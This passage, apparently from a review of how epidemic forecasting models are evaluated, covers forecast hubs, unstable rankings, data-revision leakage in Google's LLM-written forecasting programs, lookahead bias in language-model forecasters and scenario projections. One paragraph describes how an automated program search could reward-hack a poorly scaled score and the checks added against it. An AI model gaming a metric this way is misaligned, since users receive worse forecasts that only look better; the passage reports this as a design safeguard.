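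In Europe, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched a hub called RespiCast in 2023 to forecast flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections. An ECDC expert quoted in Vaccines Today's *Disease forecasting* said the hub grew from 15 models by seven teams to 25 models by ten teams from one season to the next. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers 26 countries over the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25. The hub's ensemble beat both the persistence baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, although its intervals tended to be somewhat too narrow. Its lead shrank in some weeks, and the study lists likely causes including fewer participating teams, noisier data, reporting delays and the course of the epidemic. Several of these can occur in the same week, so it is hard to say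 how much each one mattered.

### Turning points

Over the 2022–23 season, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained an average of 86% of outcomes one week ahead. In the worst week, in late November, they contained only 29%, when admissions were climbing steeply toward an early December peak of 26,600. For forecasts four weeks ahead, coverage in the worst week was 15%. In 2021–22, when the flu was milder, coverage never fell below 75% one week ahead or 62% four weeks ahead.

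Similar failures have recurred across diseases and years, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain them. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at four steep waves of COVID-19 deaths and found that forecasts were generally too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. In the Florida and North Dakota waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In the Louisiana and Michigan waves, they contained at least 95%, but were so wide that they would have been little help in planning hospital capacity.

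The ensemble could also lose its lead at such times. Its four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths were worst in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

For case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into four phases (rising, peak, falling and low point) using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Most models did worse while cases were rising or falling than at peaks and low points, and generally did worst while cases were rising. Forecasters couldn't know the phase of a future week, so these results are best read as diagnostics. Only the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, an ensemble that one team submitted, beat the baseline in all four phases.

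The persistence baseline never predicts a change, but its wide intervals let it beat many models even while cases were rising or falling. Suppose the latest count is 100. The baseline predicts 100, with a 95% interval of 40–160, and a model predicts 120, with an interval of 110–130. The outcome is 155. The model got the direction right and its central prediction was closer, but its WIS (using only the median and this interval) is 28.7, compared with 20.3 for the baseline. The hub's ensemble often had a milder version of the same problem. In several major waves, it indicated whether cases would probably rise or fall, but not how fast.

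In the 2023–24 flu season, coverage was lowest on 30 December, during the week admissions peaked. CDC also notes that the ensemble's 50% intervals missed the national rise in November and the decline in January. Those misses are weaker evidence of a problem, since 50% intervals should miss half the time.

### Unstable rankings

Last season's rankings were an imperfect guide for a hospital planner choosing which model to follow. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22, with a relative WIS of 1.02, but was the best model the next season, with 0.61. Flusion, the best model in 2023–24, was new that year and so had no past ranking. Past performance was still of some use. CMU-TimeSeries came first in 2021–22 and second in 2022–23, and was the only submitted model to beat the ensemble in both seasons.

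Some models were also erratic within a season. In 2021–22, seven FluSight models each had most of their forecasts split between the best and worst quarters of the rankings. Cramer and colleagues saw the same pattern in two models of COVID-19 deaths and attributed it to overconfidence. Such a model's lead after a few quiet weeks is poor evidence of how it will perform in a surge.

Choosing a type of model is no safer than choosing a particular model. Hines and colleagues reviewed ten FluSight seasons, from 2014/15 to 2024/25 with a gap for the pandemic, and found that no type consistently came out ahead. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models when the target was flu-like illness, but the differences were no longer consistent after the target changed to hospital admissions. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, both before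 and after the pandemic and the change of target, which probably makes its advantage the most dependable FluSight result.

The best way to weight the models also changed between seasons. Frutos and colleagues tested several ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent scores. A median weighted by scores from the previous six weeks beat FluSight's equal-weight median in 2022–23 and 2023–24, both nationally and for the states, but did worse on both in 2024–25. They suggest that using scores from fewer weeks may work better in turbulent seasons because it shifts weight faster to models that are tracking the latest trend, though three seasons are too few to test that idea. They conclude that the equal-weight median may be the better choice for now.

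### Comparing scores from different years

Rankings also depend on the scoring scale. CDC's evaluation for 2023–24 used the logarithm of admissions, while the main results for the two previous seasons used the admissions themselves. The 2022–23 evaluation reports both, and the choice made a large difference for one model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP. Its relative WIS was 1.88 on the ordinary scale, the worst of all 18 models, but 0.82 on the log scale, which beat the baseline and put it in the top half. A limited number of very large misses probably caused its poor score on the ordinary scale. Most models moved much less, and the same five led on both scales. Still, anyone who compares a model's published scores for 2022–23 and 2023–24 may mistake the change of scale for a change in skill.

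Because the forecast target changed from doctor visits to hospital admissions, Hines and colleagues could only compare models within each season, then check whether the same kinds of model tended to do well before and after the change. This is sensible, but a model's rank also depends on which other models entered. CDC's 2023–24 evaluation included 28 models, and according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 38 qualified for the next one. If the added models are about as good as the rest, tenth place is a better result among 38 models than among 28.

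CDC now also collects forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu. Teams' past accuracy in forecasting hospital admissions may give some guidance to how well they will predict this percentage, but evaluators will still need to measure accuracy on the new target separately.

### Teams that join, leave and revise their models

A change in participants can change a hub's results even if no model improves. The share of FluSight models that beat the baseline rose from about a quarter in 2021–22 to two thirds in 2022–23. Only one of the eight models with the worst relative WIS in the first season was included in the second season's evaluation, compared with seven of the eight best submitted models. Some of the missing teams may have renamed their model or submitted too few forecasts to qualify, but the departure of weak models would have raised the share by itself. The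 share would also have risen if the baseline did badly in a fast-moving season.

The same problem affects a result in the ten-year review. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years of participation tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may well learn from experience, but if teams with poor results are more likely to quit, the experienced teams will be better on average even if nobody learns anything. Following the same teams over time would help separate the two explanations, although a team might also improve because it got better data or hired more people.

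By most measures, LNQ-ens1 had the best case forecasts in the US COVID-19 hub, ahead of the hub's own ensemble. But its team submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the study period and stopped in June 2021, just before Delta. Its relative WIS therefore doesn't measure how it would have handled Delta or Omicron, the waves in which other forecasts failed badly. Its high ranking may be due to a better model or to missing those waves.

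Teams that stay often change the model they submit under the same name. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, which adapts a method for filling in missing parts of images to complete a flu season's curve. In 2023–24 it ranked 20th of 27 models, with a relative WIS of 1.10, and its 50% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes. After the team refined the training data and the algorithm, it placed among the top models in 2024–25. The revisions probably helped, although the season also changed and one good year could be partly luck. The difference between the two seasons is therefore weak evidence that the performance of any one version is unstable.

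Evaluators also leave out teams that submit too few forecasts. Lopez and colleagues received forecasts from 67 teams and kept 24, and Sherratt and colleagues evaluated 29 of 48 models. These rules make comparisons fairer, but the results then describe teams with the staff and persistence to submit every week, and would miss a good method from a team that submitted only occasionally.

The total of 9.7 million case forecasts greatly overstates the independent evidence. About 97% of the forecasts were for counties, and all of them came from 73 weeks and a few national waves. Lopez and colleagues also found that the ensemble's relative scores tended to be similar in neighboring states.

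It is even harder to learn from a hub's archive why one model did better than another. Successful models of COVID-19 deaths differed in their data, assumptions and structure all at once. Teams often filed only brief descriptions of their models. The one for LNQ-ens1 mentions three machine learning models whose weights the team chose by hand each week. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its success came from one of those models, the data, the hand-picked weights or something else. Finding out would require running the same model with and without each part, and the hub didn't collect such experiments. Ray, Wang and colleagues ran them for Flusion, but only after the season was over.

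## Retrospective tests against real-time tests

A team can rerun its model on an archived season in days, while a real-time test takes a whole winter. The rerun is also easy to score, because the archive already holds the rival forecasts and the outcomes. But a rerun can give the model information that no forecaster had at the time, and that advantage is easy to mistake for skill. Google's AI system for writing forecasting software has been tested both retrospectively, for 2024/25, and in real time, for 2025/26.

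### How the system writes a forecasting model

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which works on any task that a computer can score. The user supplies the data, a description of the task and a metric, such as the average WIS over some past weeks. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it in an isolated environment and scores its forecasts. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, gives the language model its code and score, and asks for a better version. The programs form a tree, with each new one branching from the one it revises.

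If ERA always revised the best program, it could get stuck on an approach that has no more to give. It therefore picks the program with the highest value of

rank score + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V)

The rank score is higher for programs with better results, n is the number of programs so far, and c is a constant that the researchers set to 1. V counts a program together with all its descendants, and N is the sum of V over the whole tree. With 100 programs and N = 400, the second term is 0.10 for a program that ERA has never revised (V = 1) and 0.02 for one with eight descendants (V = 9). ERA can therefore choose a program with few descendants to revise next, even if its rank score is slightly lower.

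Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs. Users can also add research ideas to the prompt, such as a short description of a model that a team submitted to the hub. The search seems to work better than asking the language model for a program many times. On a flu forecasting task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best program from a tree search had a WIS of 72.7, compared with 92.4 for the best of many independent attempts. Both scores come from the validation weeks, which the researchers used to compare programs, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in later weeks.

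### The claim for 2024/25

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories during the 2024/25 season. For each stretch of the season, ERA searched for the program that did best over the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the following weeks. The resulting model, Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 25.9, which was 11% better than the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble, a forecast that few single models beat.

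The six-week window kept future outcomes out of the choice of program, but the data could still include later corrections because the researchers used the figures as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. They acknowledge in their methods section that this ignored possible differences from the data available on each forecast date.

Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for one week, later corrects the figure to 130, and has 130 again the next week. A persistence forecast made from the first report is 30 too low. The same method applied to the corrected figure gives exactly the right number.

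The paper also reports that 14 ERA-written models beat the hub's ensemble. Most were hybrids, for which the researchers had a language model compare two existing models and then told ERA to combine their best parts. This is much weaker evidence than the season-long result, because the test compared more than 30 models on only three forecast dates (5, 12 and 19 April 2025), so some would probably have come out ahead by luck. The best hybrid had a WIS of 11.63 in those weeks and the hub's ensemble had 12.85. Google Retrospective, the winner over the full season, had 14.39, 12% worse than the ensemble.

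### How much of the gain came from revised data

Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts and sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest available figure later changed. A ratio below 1 means Google Retrospective performed better.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | WIS relative to the hub ensemble | Same, with all smaller changes included |
|---|---|---|---|
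| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Google Retrospective was 31% better where the latest figure was revised by more than 25%, and no better where it was revised by 1% or less. The nine cases with the largest revisions, measured in admissions, accounted for 20% of the total gain. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting made the data especially unreliable, accounted for 28%.

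The tie in the top row may overstate how well Google's model did. Hub teams couldn't know which figures would later be revised, so they had reason to widen their intervals everywhere, and wider intervals score worse when the data turn out to be right. ERA had learned from a corrected series, so its intervals didn't need to allow for revisions.

Bracher and Funk's table doesn't quite establish their conclusion that leakage can explain "virtually the entire performance gain". If leakage explained the whole gain, we would expect the advantage to grow steadily with the size of the revision, but it was 8% in the 1–5% group and only 5% in the 5–10% group. Google Retrospective was still 6% ahead across all cases with revisions of up to 10%, which make up about 61% of the total. The last two rows of the table imply that the cases with the largest revisions produced roughly half of the overall gain.

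A revision of 1–5% could produce an 8% advantage if the model magnifies it by extrapolating trends. Suppose two bell-curve forecasts have the same standard deviation σ, but one is centered correctly and the other is off by b. The second has an expected CRPS that is higher by a fraction of about b²/(2σ²). If σ is 15% of admissions and a 3% revision passes straight into the forecast, expected CRPS rises by only about 2%. An 8% advantage would need an error of about 6%. A model that extrapolates trends can turn a 3% revision into a larger error than that. If admissions were 100 last week and the new figure is also 100, it predicts 100 from then on. If the new figure is really 103, it projects growth of 3% a week and reaches 116 four weeks later.

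So leakage could account for all or only some of the 8%. The table sorts cases by the latest figure alone, and corrections to earlier weeks may also have helped. Real skill and chance are other possible explanations.

Sorting by the absolute size of the revision supports Bracher and Funk better. Where the latest figure changed by no more than 10 admissions, again about 61% of cases, the advantage was just 2%. But small absolute revisions tend to occur in places with few admissions, so this is weaker evidence about the large states that dominate an average WIS.

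Aygün and colleagues cited plots for five places to argue that the gain reflected better forecasting and not "statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk point out that in one of these places, Washington DC, the hub's forecasts repeatedly fail to line up with the preceding data. This would be expected if the hub's teams had been looking at different data.

This is strong evidence that leakage produced a large part of the 11%, and weaker evidence that it produced nearly all of it. Running ERA again with the data as they stood on each forecast date would settle the question.

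### The real-time trial

Google then submitted forecasts to the hubs during the 2025/26 season, in a fully prospective trial reported in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026). ERA wrote a varied set of models for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, and the team combined them into an ensemble for each disease. These ensembles consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' own ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data to learn from. Leakage from revisions can't explain this result, because the forecasts were archived before the corrected data existed.

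The scoring was also not fully independent of the people who built the system. Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-wrote the trial paper. RSV had no public leaderboard at the time, so Google relied on its own analysis. This lack of independence matters less than it would in a private test, because anyone can download the submissions and score them again.

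The leaderboards in Google's report used WIS on the log scale, but the 11% claim for the previous season used untransformed admissions. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the system's lead grew or shrank.

The choice of scale also affected the search. Martinson and colleagues found in retrospective experiments that optimizing a log-scale score prevented reward hacking, which means improving the score without doing the intended task any better. The ordinary scale could allow this. If one large state has a WIS of 200 and ten small ones have a WIS of 1 each, the average is 19.1. A program that lowers the large state's WIS to 180 and doubles all the others brings the average down to 18.2. The search would keep that program, even though its forecasts are worse in ten of the eleven states. On the log scale, the ten small states would count for much more.

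A better score may not be enough if the user wants a particular kind of model. A program meant to simulate infection could end up using a statistical shortcut that scores well. The team added an automated judge to check whether each program still followed its intended scientific theory. Such checks matter more with tree search, because a system that tries thousands of programs is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the score.

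### Why both results can be true

A system may be good even if a leaky test can't show it. Where the data barely changed in 2024/25, Google Retrospective matched one of the strongest forecasts available, a result Bracher and Funk call impressive.

The system had also changed by the next season. Google Retrospective used the single program that had scored best in the latest validation weeks, while the 2025/26 entry combined several. When a program scores best among thousands on six weeks of data, luck has probably contributed to its score, and averaging several programs reduces the effect of luck. The earlier test couldn't have measured the benefit of combining programs.

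Conditions also differ between seasons, and hub rankings have often changed with them. Even within one season, which model ranks first can depend on the measure. In 2024–25, after its team's revisions, InfluPaint ranked first of 36 flu models on average WIS but 11th on relative WIS, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*.

### Hindsight in an English hospital forecast

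A rerun can benefit from hindsight even without data revisions. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) covers a case in which the data hardly changed. The UK Health Security Agency sends the health service two-week forecasts of flu and COVID-19 admissions. Each week that winter, its staff combined whichever models were working into an operational ensemble. After the season, the researchers reran every model for every week and built every possible three-model ensemble, 10 from the five flu models and 20 from the six COVID-19 models.

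They scored forecasts of the number of admissions with WIS per head of population. They used the ranked probability score for forecasts of direction, meaning whether admissions would rise by at least 20%, fall by at least 20% or stay between the two. For COVID-19, the operational ensembles were on average 43% worse than the reruns on the number of admissions and 280% worse on direction. For flu, they were 22% worse on direction but 47% better on the number of admissions.

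The 280% figure may exaggerate the practical difference. If a forecaster gives 80% to "stable" and 10% to each alternative, and admissions stay stable, the ranked probability score is 0.01. With probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the score is 0.04, which is 300% worse, although a hospital manager would have learned much the same thing from either forecast.

Later corrections changed the COVID-19 data by an average of 1.3% and the flu data by 4%, so leakage from revisions probably had a small effect. But the reruns used the final form of each model, after staff had worked on it during the season it was forecasting. They also used some models from the first week, even though staff had introduced them only later. In real time, staff sometimes left a model out because its predictions looked unrealistic or because they couldn't fix a fault before the deadline, a limit that reruns don't have.

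Hindsight doesn't explain the whole gap, because the reruns also combined their models differently. The operational ensembles pooled random samples from each model's forecast, while the reruns used the simpler averaging that hubs use. The operational ensembles could also include more than three models, and staff used their judgment to leave some models out. These two differences may help explain why the operational ensembles did so much better than the reruns on flu admissions. The study doesn't separate these effects.

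Retrospective tests therefore don't always make a system look better than it was, but they measure something different from real-time tests. A hospital receives whatever the staff and software can produce by the deadline, and only a record made at the time includes the weeks when something broke.

### Language models and questions that already have answers

Researchers often test language models as forecasters by asking about events that have already happened, while trying to restrict the model to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcome can still reach the model.

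The choice of questions in a retrospective test can reveal their answers. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question. But if a tester in 2025 includes it in a set of questions that all have known answers, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by this kind of deduction. Hub targets don't have this problem, because hospitals report a number every week whatever happens.

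Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One such dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions.

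**Training data.** A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to predict. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data is supposed to end, but they don't guarantee it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When it was told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October.

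*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to use only what it knew before a given date did not make old questions a fair substitute for new ones. The paper tested nine models on 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If the instruction had worked, each model would have done equally well on questions from before and after its real training cutoff.

A forecast can reflect both memory and skill, as may have happened in Google's COVID-19 test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examined a language model's predictions of companies' capital spending. Before the training cutoff, the predictions were more accurate where the model was more likely to have memorized the outcome. After the cutoff, the paper reports, this extra accuracy vanished, but the predictions still had some value. The evidence that they kept some value is firmer than the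 evidence that the extra accuracy vanished, because the paper's measure of memorization was almost zero for every company after the cutoff, which left hardly any variation for detecting an effect.

Many AI forecasters search the web, and testers usually try to block information from after a question's cutoff date with the search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. With Google's filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and searches for 41% returned a page that revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

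A page can keep its old date while its contents change. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 that now listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer. If the question is whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war gives the answer away.

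El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes/no questions. Given only pages without leaks, a language model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Given only pages with serious leaks, it scored 0.108. Leaks probably inflate accuracy less in typical published tests, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and removed the harmless pages that would normally dilute the leaks. They also used the same language model to detect leaks and to make the forecasts. Two people checked 134 of its leak ratings and agreed with 76% of them, and most of the disagreements were by one step on the rating scale.

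Removing leaky pages may not be enough. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The pages may well have been old, but a search engine trained on data from the pandemic can rank them by what mattered later.

Paleka and colleagues argue that the tests can't rule out such leaks as the reason for a published system's results, but they don't prove that this is true of any system.

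### The repairs and their cost in time

For epidemic data, the basic fix is to rerun each forecast with the version of the data that was available on its date. This requires someone to have saved those versions, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the corrected series. Bracher and Funk point to existing systems that retrieve old versions of US COVID-19 data, and to newer tools that store them for repeated scoring.

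The equivalent for language models is a frozen collection of documents. *Hindcast* (2026) replays prediction markets using Reddit posts from January 2024 to January 2026. Its archive stores each post as captured at the time of posting, so later edits can't change it, and the same cutoff rule applies to every search. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses about 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. It dates each article by the page's own metadata where possible, and otherwise by the time a crawler saved the page. Using the crawl time for every article would be safer, because a saved copy can't contain anything written after it was saved. A page's own date can be wrong, and El Lahib and colleagues found a page with a last-updated date in 2020 that described events of 2023.

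Freezing the documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing a model only on events after its release date, since a model whose weights no longer change can't have learned about them. But a newly released model has almost no resolved events to be tested on. Vintages have a similar gap, because a modeler who knows how the winter went can still choose a method that suits it, even with later corrections removed from the data.

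Recording forecasts before the outcome closes all these gaps, but developers then have to wait for the scores. For a flu forecast submitted on 10 December for the week ending 3 January, CDC publishes the first figure on 7 January, four weeks after submission. In ERA's search, each program builds on the scores of earlier ones, so searching through 2,000 programs at four weeks per score would take about 150 years. Developers of such systems have to use past data during the search and can reserve live scoring for the finished system.

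One live season may also be too short to rank forecasters reliably. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2024 who treats one result of the US presidential election as certain and bases every other prediction on it. If the guess is right, the forecaster may beat better-calibrated rivals. They recommend testing over several separate periods so that one lucky assumption can't decide the ranking, but for seasonal flu each period takes another year.

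No one can schedule a live test for the next pandemic. A developer who wants to know how a new system would perform in a wave like Omicron has to run it on the Omicron wave itself, using the saved vintages of the data.

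## Judging predictions that depend on decisions

When a model is rerun on the Omicron wave, the data it is tested against also reflect decisions people made during that wave, some of which may have been reactions to forecasts. If a forecast of a surge persuades enough people to stay home, the surge may not come, and the forecast will score badly even though it was useful. Forecasters expect this effect to be small within a few weeks, which is one reason the hubs usually forecast only that far ahead. Over several months, the outcome depends on policies, vaccine uptake and new variants that nobody can reliably predict.

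### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In an epidemic, a warning can make the predicted outcome less likely.

Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an epidemic in which people reduced their contacts as infections rose. A fast response lowered the peak by about 8%. When people responded to a forecast of the peak instead, it fell by about 12%. Forecasts that were too high could lower the peak more than accurate ones, and forecasts that were too low raised it. These percentages depend on the assumed strength of people's response, so they don't measure the effect in a real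 epidemic.

Evidence that real forecasts change outcomes is indirect. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that many transmission models substantially overestimated how fast transmission would grow, probably because people and governments reacted as conditions worsened. But they may have been reacting to the news or to full hospitals, so the overestimates don't show that the forecasts had an effect.

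A performative forecast can still be correct. Suppose a surge has an 80% chance if forecasters announce a probability of zero, and each percentage point they announce lowers that chance by half a point:

actual probability = 0.8 − 0.5 × announced probability

A forecast of 80% would be wrong because it would lower the chance to 40%, but a forecast of 53% would result in a 53% chance. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts that economists proved in 1954 that such self-consistent forecasts exist if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

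A team could reach the 53% by repeatedly retraining its model on the latest outcomes, which would give forecasts of 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if, among other conditions, the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. If each percentage point in the announced forecast lowered the chance by a full point, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and zero forever. A team that ignored the feedback would see the distribution keep shifting but not that its own forecasts were causing the shift.

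Decisions often change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%. The surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. A forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because no surge follows, and a forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does.

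Perdomo proves that forecasters can stay calibrated even in such cases by randomizing, but the resulting forecasts can be useless. In the distancing example, a forecaster could choose at random between 50% and 51%. Surges would follow about half of the forecasts, as predicted, but nobody would learn anything about when to expect one.

A conditional forecast is more useful here. "A surge without distancing, and none with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

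### Projecting under stated assumptions

Scenario hubs collect conditional forecasts of this kind, which modelers call projections. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub opened in December 2020 and ran 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly every round crossed two factors to make four scenarios, for example low or high vaccine uptake with a less or more transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. From the fourth round, the hub combined the teams' projections in a linear pool, averaging their probabilities at each value after dropping the highest and lowest.

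In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined the hub's 14 published rounds. They first checked whether reality fell between the two levels that each pair of scenarios assumed. It did for 14 of the 19 assumptions they could check: all eight about variants and waning immunity, but only 6 of the 11 rounds' assumptions about vaccine uptake. People's decisions may have been harder to foresee than the virus's behavior. But almost any outcome will fall between two assumptions that are far enough apart, so this count is weak evidence of how informative the scenarios were.

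### Scoring the scenarios closest to reality

The researchers then scored only the projections whose assumptions had come closest to what happened. They dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant made up more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with later data on vaccination and variants and kept the closest scenario, or the closest two if they couldn't tell which was closer.

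Unforeseen variants invalidated half of the published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The hub also canceled a round before publication because Omicron had made its scenarios obsolete. Later rounds included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity. The researchers counted these rounds as valid throughout, partly because they had no data to check how much immunity the real variants evaded.

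The hub's ensemble was compared mainly with a naive model and with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. The naive model was a persistence baseline, left unchanged for the whole round. Each Forecast Hub forecast used in the comparison was made four weeks before the week it predicted.

| Target | WIS relative to naive model | WIS relative to four-week forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
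| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 | 79% |
| Hospitalizations | 0.61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 | 78% |

The naive model is a weak baseline after several months, while the four-week forecasts used newer data than most of the projections. A hospital planning half a year ahead couldn't have used those forecasts, so scoring worse than them doesn't make the projections worthless. However, the projections had an advantage, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers chose among the hub's four scenarios afterwards. The projections' coverage of about 79% was below target but far better than the median of about 40% for individual models.

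The ensemble's median projection got the direction (up, down or flat) right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, but it correctly projected only 24% of increases.

Good assumptions didn't guarantee good projections. Two rounds in 2021 assumed a range of transmissibility that included the Delta variant's actual value, but their projections missed the timing and size of its wave and scored worse than those from any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest this happened because vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast and people's behavior changed. The two rounds on the first Omicron wave did much better, and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalizations. By then, modelers had early data from South Africa, and behavior was fairly stable.

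If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and target. In the others, some projections probably came close to the outcome because errors in the assumptions offset errors in the model.

### When vaccine uptake is half the assumed level

Suppose that 2,000 older people in a state would be hospitalized over a winter if nobody had the vaccine, and that vaccination halves a person's risk. A scenario assumes 60% uptake. Model A gets the vaccine's effect right and projects 2,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 1,400 hospitalizations. Model B wrongly assumes that vaccination cuts the risk by only a quarter, so it projects 1,700. Actual uptake is 30%, so 1,700 people are hospitalized.

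| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at 60% uptake | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Observed, at 30% uptake | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Apparent error | −300 | 0 |
| What would have happened at 60% uptake | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Model's error at 60% uptake | 0 | +300 |
| Same model rerun at 30% uptake | 1,700 | 1,850 |

Model A looks bad only because uptake was half the assumed level. A health department that used Model B to decide whether to fund a vaccination campaign would underestimate the campaign's benefit by half, even though Model B looks perfect.

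Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two sources of error with a simple identity:

projection − observation = (projection − outcome under the assumed conditions) + (outcome under the assumed conditions − observation)

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the scenario's. For A they are 0 and −300, and for B they are +300 and −300. Howerton and Lessler, who worked on the 2023 evaluation, now advise against its method of scoring the scenarios closest to reality unless nothing better is possible. In their simulation of 50 places, that method gave biased estimates of the models' errors, because even the closest scenario differed from reality.

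### Why the correction needs a causal assumption

Nobody observed the most important figure in the table, the 1,400 hospitalizations that would have occurred at 60% uptake. We could calculate it only because we assumed that vaccination halves the risk, which is a claim about cause and effect.

Estimating the figure from states that did reach 60% could mislead an evaluator if people in those states were healthier. Suppose only 1,600 would have been hospitalized there without the vaccine, and 1,120 at 60% uptake. An evaluator who treated the states as comparable would conclude that model A's projection was 280 too high, even though it was exactly right.

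*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) sets out three conditions for scoring a prediction of outcomes under a treatment that not everyone received. The paper is about clinical predictions, but the conditions also apply to the states.

The treatment has to mean the same thing wherever it occurs, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. If one state reached 60% uptake in October and another in January, the first condition would fail. The second fails because vaccines also protect the people around those who get them. The evaluator would therefore have to compare whole communities, and travel between them could still let vaccination in one affect outcomes in another.

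Among states with similar measured characteristics, uptake must also be unrelated to how many hospitalizations each state would have had at a given level of uptake. An early wave could break this condition by scaring people into getting vaccinated while leaving many of them immune. Finally, some comparable states must have reached 60% uptake. If none did, the estimate depends entirely on a model's extrapolation.

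Rerunning the projections with the actual uptake avoids some of this. It would reveal that model B is 150 too high at 30% uptake, as in the table's last row. But that is only half of its error at 60%, so judging the original projection still requires an assumption about how the error changes with uptake. The teams also know the outcome by then and could adjust their models to fit it. Howerton and Lessler suggest that teams prepare a simple stand-in for each model in advance, which could later produce the model's projection for any level of uptake.

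In their simulation, extrapolating from reruns recovered the distribution of errors reasonably well in 14 of 20 cases, and estimating the missing outcomes from other places did so in 10 of 20. Both methods would probably do worse in practice, because the simulated models had roughly the same structure as the simulated epidemic and the data were perfect.

### CDC's season outlooks

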